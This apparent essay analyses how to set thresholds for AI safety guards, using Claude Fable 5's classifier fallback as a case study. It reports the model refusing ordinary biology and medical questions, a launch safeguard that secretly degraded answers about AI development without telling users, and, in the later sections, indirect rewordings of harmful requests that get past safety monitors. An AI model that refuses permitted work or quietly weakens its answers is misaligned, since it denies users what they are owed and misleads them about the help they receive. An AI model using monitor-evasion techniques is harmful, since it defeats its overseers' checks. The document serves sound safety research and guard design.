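European and American aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. European guidance derives this number from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these accidents caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of one in 10 million per flight hour for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them.

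Under the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that an average person living near a plant already faces. This limit is relative, like LawZero's, but it covers everything a plant does, so its closest counterpart is the whole-deployment limit.

Copying one of these numbers into a guard would be a mistake, because a chatbot produces far more answers than an airline flies hours. If a chatbot gave a billion answers a day, each with a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, there would be about one catastrophe a day. To keep the rate to one in 10,000 years, the average risk would have to be about 3 in 10 quadrillion per answer. Engineers in the older industries can estimate small risks from the failure rates of parts, which they test in large numbers, but there is no comparable way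 to test how often users will misuse an answer about chemistry.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two kinds of limit that AI companies could use. A risk threshold defines how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold defines what a model may be able to do before it needs stronger protection. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

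They also argue that regulators are ultimately the best people to define acceptable risk. The cost rule supports this. A company gets part of B, because satisfied users pay, and users complain to it when the guard annoys them. Most of L falls on people who aren't customers, such as the neighbors of somebody who makes poisonous gas, and they can't put pressure on the company by canceling a subscription. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to set θ too high, unless it expects lawsuits or a scandal.

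Regulators are tempted to set the threshold too low, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a million unanswered questions. They also don't see the system's traffic. It would be sensible for a public body to set a limit on harm per year and for the company to show how its threshold keeps within that limit. The company would also have to publish how often it withholds harmless answers, because otherwise nobody could tell how much useful information was being lost for the sake of safety.

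### The case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organizations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When separate classifiers flagged a question to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. The classifiers also covered attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one.

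Anthropic said in its launch post that it had deliberately tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they were stricter than ideal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the company's guide for developers, describes the safeguards as "tuned first for robustness". For biology, the company blocked almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months, while misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In terms of the cost rule, L was enormous and the guard couldn't yet separate harmful questions from harmless ones.

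Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably benign. The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the boundary may reach only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

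The company reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags, so it isn't the rate of needless refusals. It also can't be applied to any particular user, since a biologist could be diverted in every session and a novelist in none. The complaints came from people with questions in the affected subjects. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch brought up the older model, though the same question soon worked normally. According to Silicon Canals, an online news outlet, the model couldn't explain what a prion is without a downgrade. it-daily's *False Positives* describes developers' reports that words in a program such as "hook" and "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, could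 trigger the switch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In independent tests, the effect was concentrated in certain kinds of questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's guard had blocked, the combined score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When Vals AI counted those questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. The difference comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the guard must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. Yet the score on Vals AI's overall index,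 which covers many kinds of work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson et al., 2026) found the same pattern in medicine. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resemble US medical licensing exam questions. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong, and 96.6% on the questions it answered. The 96.6% isn't directly comparable with other models' scores, since those models answered nearly everything. But all three comparison models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so most of the refused questions weren't hard.

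On RareBench, where a model suggests diagnoses from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Many involved inherited metabolic disorders of childhood, such as phenylketonuria, which doctors have long known how to diagnose. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the sentence telling the model it was a clinical assistant and asked again, it still refused 90.7% of those cases. Of three Marfan syndrome cases, it answered two and refused one.

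Okonkwo and colleagues also searched their logs for answers from Opus 4.8 and found none among 1,945 refusals, which they saw as inconsistent with Anthropic's description. There may be a simpler explanation. According to the developer guide, software that calls the model directly gets a refusal unless the developer turns on the fallback in each request. A user of Anthropic's own app and a hospital with its own software could therefore have had very different experiences with the same guard.

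The threshold soon became stricter. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. If that is right, the change is hard to justify under the cost rule, because sending the question to Opus 4.8 prevents very little harm.

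On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards after rewriting the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should now mostly go through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so professional biologists and drug developers still can't use Fable 5 for their work, according to the company. Flagged biology questions now go to the newer Claude Opus 5.

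If the new classifier still catches nearly everything Anthropic wants to block, about 85% of the biology fallbacks before the change were for requests the company is now willing to let Fable 5 answer. That would mean at most about 15% of the flags were right by the new standard, close to the 9% in the made-up example. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (research that could help or hurt), but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

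### Alternatives to outright refusal

A weaker model changes the calculation because a flagged user still gets something. Let B′ be the value of its answer if harmless and L′ the damage if harmful. The guard should release the stronger model's answer when

p < (B − B′) / ((B − B′) + (L − L′)).

Suppose the weaker model gives 90% of the value and can do only 1% of the damage. With L at 10,000 B, θ falls from about 0.0001 to about 0.00001, so a good fallback justifies a guard about ten times stricter. This is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's general approach. If the weaker model still gives 90% of the value but can do 99.9% of the damage instead, θ rises to about 0.01, because diverting the question hardly reduces the harm.

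The value the fallback preserves depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, it kept the combined score near the top. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it worked on alone. When the guard diverted some or all of a task to Opus 4.8, the completion rate was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the fallback may have lowered the completion rate by less than the 5.2-point difference.

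The handover can also happen in the middle of an answer. Bricken and colleagues explain that the program then keeps what Fable 5 has written and has Opus 4.8 continue it. This is convenient for someone debugging code. But if the opening contains the difficult step of a dangerous method, the weaker model may be able to finish what it couldn't have started, which would make L′ larger than tests of that model alone indicate.

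A partial answer still comes from the stronger model but leaves out the dangerous details. For the question about cleaning products, it might name the products to keep apart, describe the symptoms of poisoning and explain what to do, without saying which mixture fills a room with gas fastest. OpenAI trains its models to do something similar. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes judging the safety of the answer instead of sorting questions into those to answer and those to refuse. It reports that this made the model more helpful and its remaining mistakes less severe.

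A system that can produce several kinds of response should compare the expected values of all of them. A response's expected value is its value minus the probability of harm times L. The table uses made-up figures for one question, with L set to 10,000 B.

| Response | Value, in units of B | Probability of harm | Expected value, in units of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 2 in 10,000 | −1 |
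| Weaker model's answer | 0.8 | 5 in 100,000 | 0.3 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the full answer's estimated probability of harm is above the threshold, a guard that can only release or withhold that answer would withhold it, and the user would lose a partial answer that was worth giving. Offering partial answers requires extra drafts, which take time and computing power, and the guard has to score each one. The user should also know that something is missing, because a nurse who takes a partial list of drug interactions for a complete one may be worse off than with no list.

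Refusing outright takes few resources and tells the user plainly to look elsewhere, but it can mislead people who evaluate these systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, documentation for its testing software, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. Testers who want to separate the two have to record refusals explicitly.

Companies can also reduce needless refusals without raising θ by finding out who is asking. Anthropic, for example, offers some biology researchers access with fewer safeguards. If 1 in 1,000 anonymous users who ask a certain question intends harm, but only 1 in 100,000 verified researchers does, the probability of deliberate harm is about 100 times lower for the researchers, so the system may answer them at the same threshold. However, legitimate users without an institution to vouch for them, such as independent researchers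 and students, may still be refused.

Fable 5 also launched with a less honest alternative to refusing. When a request appeared to be about developing advanced AI models, the system deliberately weakened its answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust any of its answers, and within about a day Anthropic apologized and promised to make these safeguards visible. A secretly weakened answer can be worse than a refusal because the user may rely on it.

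Anthropic's explanation for using hidden safeguards, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, was that people can probe visible ones, so those have to be robust and take time to get right. Hidden ones could be narrower, with very few false positives. The company now calls this the wrong tradeoff, but a user who can see when the guard reacts can still change the question and try again.

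## Many questions in sequence: accumulated risk and what refusals reveal

A threshold limits the risk from one answer, but a chatbot may give the same user thousands. In the exploding-bandit game of Bengio and colleagues, for example, a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a total risk of

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

To keep the total risk at 10%, designers would have to set θ at about 0.42%, or about 0.01% for a game of 1,000 pulls.

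This calculation treats the risks as independent. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in long conversations, uses a cruder rule that doesn't need this assumption. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is never more than the sum of the chances for each reply, so a thousand replies with a risk of 1 in a million each have a total risk of at most 1 in 1,000. For the bandit, the rule gives a useless limit of 250%. The rule also counts only replies that are unsafe by themselves, so it misses harm from a combination of safe ones.

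The LawZero guard limits how much each answer can increase the log-odds of the harm event H. Suppose the limit is 1 and the guard releases 1,000 answers that each add 0.01. If the increases add up, the total is 10, and the odds of H rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A probability of 1 in a million becomes about 2.2%.

Whether the increases add up depends on how the answers lead to harm. In a long project, each answer might raise the chance of success by 1% of whatever it was before, so the effects compound. But suppose the chance that somebody is poisoned starts at 1 in a million, and answers to 1,000 strangers each add 1 in 100 million. Each answer alone still scores 0.01, but together they raise the chance to only about 11 in a million, an increase of 2.4 in log-odds instead of 10.

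### A limit for the whole deployment

Bengio and colleagues use two separate limits in their 2026 paper. The threshold θ applies to one answer, while the whole-deployment limit, A_safe, applies to everything the guarded system releases. It requires that

log-odds of H with the guarded system running − log-odds of H if the system always outputs "noprediction" ≤ A_safe.

The guard checks θ using the Predictor's own estimates, but A_safe is defined by the exact posterior, which nobody can compute. A company therefore can't confirm that it is within the limit by adding up the guard's scores.

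According to the paper, keeping every answer below θ doesn't guarantee that the total stays below A_safe, because many acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect. Designers have to either check the total separately for their own H and system or assume it is low enough.

The total risk from several answers can be too high even if the guard estimates the risk of each one perfectly. Suppose a user is going to ask two questions whose answers contain the same dangerous fact, and learning it raises the probability of H from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The paper's definition scores each answer while holding fixed how the guard treats all other questions. If the guard is going to release one answer, the other scores zero because the user will learn the fact anyway. The rule therefore allows the guard to release both, which raises the log-odds of H by 4.6 compared with releasing neither.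 The rule also allows the guard to withhold both, because each answer scores 4.6 if the guard is going to withhold the other.

More training doesn't close this gap. Bengio and colleagues show that a Predictor matching the exact posterior would be safe in the long run, but this result assumes that the total risk for that posterior is within A_safe. Their main theorem gives a useful bound only if dangerous Predictors are rare among those of similar accuracy. If the exact posterior led to too much total risk, the most accurate Predictors would probably be dangerous too.

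They argue that serious harm is rare because it requires the guard to underestimate risk many times in a coordinated way. But risk can accumulate without any underestimates. In their mental-health example, the chatbot might give a user 100 replies, each of which the guard correctly scores at 0.05. With θ at 0.1, the guard releases them all. If the increases add up, the odds of severe harm to that user rise about 148-fold.

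### Spending a risk budget

Bengio and colleagues suggest treating A_safe as a budget. Designers first need to establish how the effects of single answers combine, which the paper leaves to them. If the total effect is never more than the sum of the individual effects, they can divide the budget equally among the answers, and θ is each answer's share. If A_safe is 1, θ is 0.001 for 1,000 answers and 1 in a billion for a billion answers, which is far too small a change for any guard to estimate.

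A more flexible method subtracts each released answer's score from the total risk still allowed. A pancake recipe scores zero, which leaves more of that total for answers that carry some risk.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) works out such a scheme in detail for copyright. It limits how far a model's text can depart from that of a reference model considered safe. The program measures the departure at each token as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. Suppose the allowance is 0.1 per token, ignoring a starting deduction that depends on the prompt. If the first token uses 0.02, the second can use up to 0.18. After 100 tokens the total can't exceed 10, so no text of that length is more than e¹⁰ times as likely as it would be under the safe model.

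This works because the probability of a text is exactly the product of its tokens' probabilities, which the program can read from both models. Harm has no such product rule, so a guard has to estimate the effect of each answer.

Errors in those estimates can use up the budget by themselves. Suppose the true effect of every answer is zero, but the guard's estimate is equally likely to be 0.001 too high or 0.001 too low. The formula turns negative scores into zero, so the errors don't cancel, and each answer uses 0.0005 of the budget on average. A budget of 1 would be gone after about 2,000 harmless answers.

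A shared budget is also unfair. The guard might answer a question on Monday and refuse the same question on Friday because other people had used up the budget. Somebody could also use it up deliberately, by asking borderline questions until the system refused everyone else.

Another option in the paper is to reset the budget, for example after each conversation or each month. This is reasonable if harm can't build up across resets. If it can, a monthly budget of 1 allows a total of 12 over a year, enough to multiply the odds by about 163,000.

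Designers could also lower θ as the budget runs down. If each answer may use at most a tenth of what remains, the total never reaches the limit. But with a starting budget of 1, θ falls below 0.001 after 44 answers that use their full allowance. The guard then withholds almost any answer with a measurable risk, however useful.

A company could avoid adding up the risks of single answers by setting the threshold from the results of whole conversations. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does this for AI agents that search for information and use tools. It applies conformal risk control, the method that chooses a threshold from past cases, to complete runs. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are comparable. For a chatbot with 999 past conversations and a limit of 1%, the chosen θ could let harm through in at most nine of them.

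This method assumes that a looser threshold never makes a conversation safer, which is false if refusals do harm, as with the parent who asks about the injector. It also can't detect harm that builds up across several conversations.

### What the guard has to remember

A guard can judge a sequence of questions only if it has a record of them. LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a predictor with hidden aims to carry out a long plan. The surrounding program can instead store the history and pass it to the guard with each new question, so people can inspect exactly what the guard was given.

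The simplest record is a running total for each user, but this can miss the most important cases. For example, two pieces of information may be harmless separately but together raise the probability of H from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Each scores zero by itself, so the total stays at zero. A guard that reads the earlier answer along with the new draft would give the draft a score of 4.6 and withhold it.

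The guard therefore needs the text of earlier conversations. Reading years of it for every question would be slow and expensive, and the company would have to store people's questions about their health, marriages and debts. Deleting old conversations protects privacy, but it also removes the evidence that a new answer would be dangerous in combination with earlier ones.

Some guards already check more than the latest question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. A flagged request that remains in the conversation can trigger the classifiers again.

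Memory is harder to use when the pieces go to different accounts. A guard that treats each account separately gives both pieces a score of zero. Treating all users as one person would make the guard far too strict, because among millions of users somebody has asked about nearly everything. It might refuse to answer a chemistry teacher because a stranger had received the other piece a year earlier.

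A better guard would estimate how likely it is that the two accounts belong to the same person. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, releasing the second piece adds about 0.001 to the log-odds of H. At 10%, it adds about 2.4, so a guard with a limit of 1 would withhold the answer. Identity checks would improve this estimate, but users would lose their anonymity. The checks also wouldn't detect two people working together, or a piece obtained from another company's chatbot.

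### Limits on judging answers one at a time

The two-piece example is a simple case of a general result. According to *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), individually permissible answers can add up to knowledge that a system is supposed to withhold, and any defense that limits this must also make the system less useful.

A harmful answer can be hard to detect even when the harm doesn't depend on other answers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) identify a setting in which reliably filtering a model's outputs would take an impractical amount of computing. They find similar difficulties with filtering prompts, and conclude that filters without access to the model's internals can't make the model safe. Such a proof shows that hard cases exist, but not how often a real guard will encounter them.

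Experiments suggest that filters leave some risk. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested several kinds of filter on a range of language models, using prompts designed to produce harmful output. More computation for filtering reduced the estimated rate of harmful output, but the rate leveled off above zero for every model and kind of filter. The results don't prove that the rate would also level off above zero with a better filter, and harmful questions are far rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. But even a tiny rate matters when someone can keep trying. If 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a person who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

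### What a refusal reveals

Refusals can also reveal the information they are meant to protect. Suppose a journalist asks a hospital's chatbot whether a certain politician is a patient there. The guard releases the draft answer if it is no, because that seems harmless, but withholds it if it is yes. A journalist who knows this can treat a refusal as a yes.

Researchers who work on database privacy have studied this problem carefully. Imagine a database with the bonuses of three employees, a, b and c, in thousands of dollars. A program called an auditor answers questions about the group but must not reveal any one person's bonus. A user asks for the largest bonus and learns that

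max(a, b, c) = 9.

The user then asks for max(a, b). If this is also 9, the auditor can answer, because the user still can't tell whether a or b is 9, and c could be anything up to 9. If it is less than 9, the answer would reveal that c = 9, so the auditor refuses. But the user can work out that the auditor refuses only when c = 9, so the refusal also reveals c's bonus.

Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin explain this by considering what the database could contain. Each answer rules out some possibilities, and a refusal that depends on the true answer rules out further ones.

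When a refusal would itself give away the answer, the LawZero guard can, oddly, release the answer. Suppose the probability that the politician's illness becomes public is 90% if the chatbot says yes and 80% if it refuses, because the journalist understands the refusal. Saying yes raises the log-odds of disclosure by only 0.81 compared with refusing, so a guard with a limit of 1 releases the answer. This makes some sense, because withholding it would protect the politician very little.

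The whole-deployment limit gives a different result because it compares the system with one that never answers. The journalist learns nothing from a refusal by that system, so the probability of H might be only 1%. Saying yes raises the log-odds of H by 6.8 from there. The answer passes the test for θ but would use up almost any reasonable A_safe.

### Deciding without the true answer

A refusal reveals nothing about the data if the auditor decides without looking at the true answer. The slides call such an auditor "simulatable", because anybody who has the questions and the earlier answers could work out its decision. In the bonus example, a simulatable auditor refuses max(a, b) whatever the bonuses are, because an answer could reveal that c = 9.

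The simulatable auditor makes more needless refusals. If the three employees are equally likely to have the largest bonus, the original auditor refuses a third of the time, while the simulatable auditor refuses every time, although two thirds of the answers would have been harmless.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a different remedy, in which the auditor works out everything each refusal reveals and uses this, along with the earlier answers, when deciding whether to answer the next question. A program can do this for sums, maximums and similar questions by calculating which values remain possible, but nobody can list everything a chatbot user might infer.

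For a question-answering system, the closest equivalent of a simulatable auditor is a guard that scores the question without reading the draft answer. The hospital's guard would refuse every question about whether a named person is a patient. The guard may also read earlier questions and answers, because the user has already seen them.

Ignoring the draft makes the guard less accurate. Suppose that of 100 draft answers to the question about cleaning products, 90 are safety warnings and 10 are usable recipes for gas. A guard that reads only the question has to treat all 100 alike, so it either withholds 90 harmless answers or releases 10 harmful ones. A guard that also reads the drafts could, at its best, avoid both errors.

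Setting the threshold for questions is also difficult. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) used two collections of harmful prompts to test a guard that scores prompts. Nearly all the AdvBench prompts got very high scores, so the system answered almost none of them over a wide range of thresholds. Loosening the threshold led it to answer many more of the harmful prompts in XSTest. The threshold that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones did not necessarily lead to the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of needless refusals.

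Scoring only the question therefore seems best kept for cases where a refusal would confirm the secret, such as questions about a named patient. For most other questions, a guard that also reads the draft answer will make fewer needless refusals.

### Charging for refused questions

Even a guard that never reads the draft reveals something about its rules, because users can tell whether a question was over the limit from whether they get an answer. An honest user learns much less from a refusal. Amer and colleagues point out that telling people a filter is in use doesn't tell them what they have lost.

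Anthropic now charges for some refused questions to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, including some that the guard blocks before the model writes anything. According to the help page, this is meant to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to three categories: biology, the development of advanced language models, and "distillation", which here means attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. In other categories, such as cybersecurity, a question is free if the guard blocks it before the model writes anything. If the guard stops an answer partway, the user pays for the question and the part already written.

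Anthropic says it chose the three categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. That is a sensible way to limit how many honest people are flagged. But because harmful questions are rare, most of the people flagged may still be honest.

The charge shows that at least one large company considers repeated probing a real problem, but not that charging solves it. If a refused question cost one cent, the 695,000 attack queries in Anthropic's tests of its older classifiers would have cost at most about $7,000. That might discourage someone probing casually, but not a well-funded group. Payment may also help the company work out which accounts belong to the same person.

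## When the guard and the answering model make the same mistakes

A guard prevents harm only when it blocks a harmful answer that the answering model would otherwise have given. Developers usually report the share of all harmful questions that a guard catches, but this figure can be very misleading because it includes questions the model would have refused anyway.

Suppose a company tests its system with 1,000 harmful questions. The answering model refuses 900 and answers 100. The guard, tested separately, catches 900 of the 1,000. If the two make their mistakes independently, the guard catches 90 of the 100 questions that the model answers, and 10 harmful answers reach users. But the questions that got past the model's safety training may also be the hardest for the guard to recognize as harmful. If it catches only 30 of those 100, 70 harmful answers reach users. The guard still catches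 900 of the 1,000 questions overall, because it catches 870 of the 900 that the model refuses.

A guard that caught only 700 of the 1,000 questions would be a better choice if those 700 included 80 of the 100 that the model answers, because only 20 harmful answers would then reach users.

### What a guard adds to the model's own refusals

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this overlap with 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, all asking for the same thing. Karne sent each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

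Karne then tested seven guards on the same requests. Four read the text, and three read the answering model's activations. Each had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The first two columns of figures are for the indirect wording. The last column covers the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

| Guard | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Let through, of the 344 |
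|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every guard did worse on the requests that the model answered. A test with blunt requests would also have ranked the guards in the wrong order. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged only 76% of the blunt requests, the lowest share among the seven guards, but it let through the fewest of the 344 requests.

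The model and the guards probably make the same mistakes because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard by calculating the average difference between its activations on blunt and indirect requests, then adding that difference to its activations on indirect requests without changing the text. The guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 26%. A difference calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, so the guard was reacting largely to style.

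An indirect request might be milder than the original, and the model might be right to answer it. To check, Karne had two graders judge the answers against the original request, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344. However, all seven guards judged the request before the model answered. A guard that also reads the draft might recognize a harmful answer to a politely worded question, but the study doesn't test this. The study also counts a request as answered if at least one of eight tries succeeds, which makes the model look more compliant than it would be on a single try.

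In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put the guard WildGuard in front of two models, sent 100 harmful requests in each test, and counted how many refusals came from the guard and how many from the model. Anyone who runs the system can easily tell the two apart, because when the guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model doesn't reply.

When the requests were disguised, the guard blocked 28 to 30 of them and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the requests were images, which WildGuard can't process, the guard produced none of the refusals. When the researchers gave the guard the undisguised version of each request, it produced 99%. No guard in real use receives that version, but Zhang and colleagues found that software for testing guards can supply it without the tester noticing.

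These percentages include requests that the model would have refused anyway, so they don't measure how much harm the guard prevented. Comparing the same models with and without the guard is more useful. In the four tests with disguised requests, WildGuard blocked 116 of 400 requests, but the number of harmful answers fell by only 59. About half of its blocks therefore seem to have made no difference. When the guard was given the plain requests instead, the number of harmful answers fell by 203. A company that relied on that version of the test would expect more than three times the real benefit.

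### Errors that language models share

The answering model can also do harm by being wrong, for example about the safe dose of a drug. A guard that makes the same mistake will miss the danger. This is most likely when the guard is another call to the answering model. In LawZero's design, the Predictor supplies both the answer and the harm estimate, so if it wrongly predicts that a dose is safe, it may recommend the dose and give a low probability of harm. The problem would be smaller if the Predictor's probabilities reflected its uncertainty, because any uncertainty about the dose should raise the harm estimate, but there would still be no independent check on the answer or the estimate.

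Different models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a comparison of 349 models on questions with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

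To compare models fairly, researchers have to allow for agreement by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, even if their errors are independent. A common measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to account for which wrong option each model prefers and how strongly.

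Researchers compared 130 models and found that more accurate models from different developers were more similar to each other. They also had nine models judge written answers from 39 others, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

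Exam questions differ from drafts that might hurt somebody, and a tempting wrong option can make models look more alike than they would in ordinary writing. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend. They also note that they have shown only a correlation.

In a test closer to what guards do, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general collection. If two models each had an error rate of 8% and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. These models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be with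 independent errors, which at that error rate is about 4.9% of cases.

The average correlation between their errors, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that they always err together, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

By this measure, three judges from three companies provide little more information than one. On a set of answers labeled for safety, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

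Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If a label is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and the analysis will count those disagreements as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation for ten weaker judges. But a few bad labels would matter much more for judges that are wrong on only 8% of cases.

### Finding a guard that makes different mistakes

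Buying the guard from a different developer, in the hope that it will have different weaknesses, doesn't seem to help much if both models are strong. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, coming from the same company was associated with only 2.2 percentage points more agreement on errors in one collection and 6.6 in another. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

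Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so much of their independence came from making extra mistakes. Such mistakes are a serious drawback in a guard, because a system with several guards usually withholds an answer if any of them flags it, and each guard's needless refusals add to the total.

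The system could instead take a majority vote among the guards, but voting works poorly when most of them make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one. Among models that got a question wrong, 87% on average chose the same wrong option.

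Karne also found little benefit from combining guards. When each guard kept its own threshold, the best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single guard. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and with its threshold loosened to flag the same share, the best single guard let through 116. Karne also tested pairs that flagged a request whenever either guard did, limiting the whole combination to flagging 1% of harmless prompts. No pair was then better than the best single guard, and all seven guards together were worse.

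Changing the training data worked much better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. With all three versions of each request labeled unsafe, the share of answered indirect requests that the guard caught rose from 24% to 98%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because that style had appeared only in harmful training examples. After Karne added harmless requests in all three styles, that rate fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the answered requests.

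The retrained guard also flagged about 9% of harmless questions with violent-sounding words, such as how to kill a process on a computer, up from 0.4%. A common remedy is to add harmless training examples that look harmful. When Karne added 1,350 of them, the rate barely changed and the guard lost all its improvement on 24 other collections. The added examples were often indirect, and the guard seems to have learned from them to treat indirect requests as safe. Another version, trained with harmless examples in several styles and a penalty for changing the scores of harmless prompts, reduced the rate to 4.8%.

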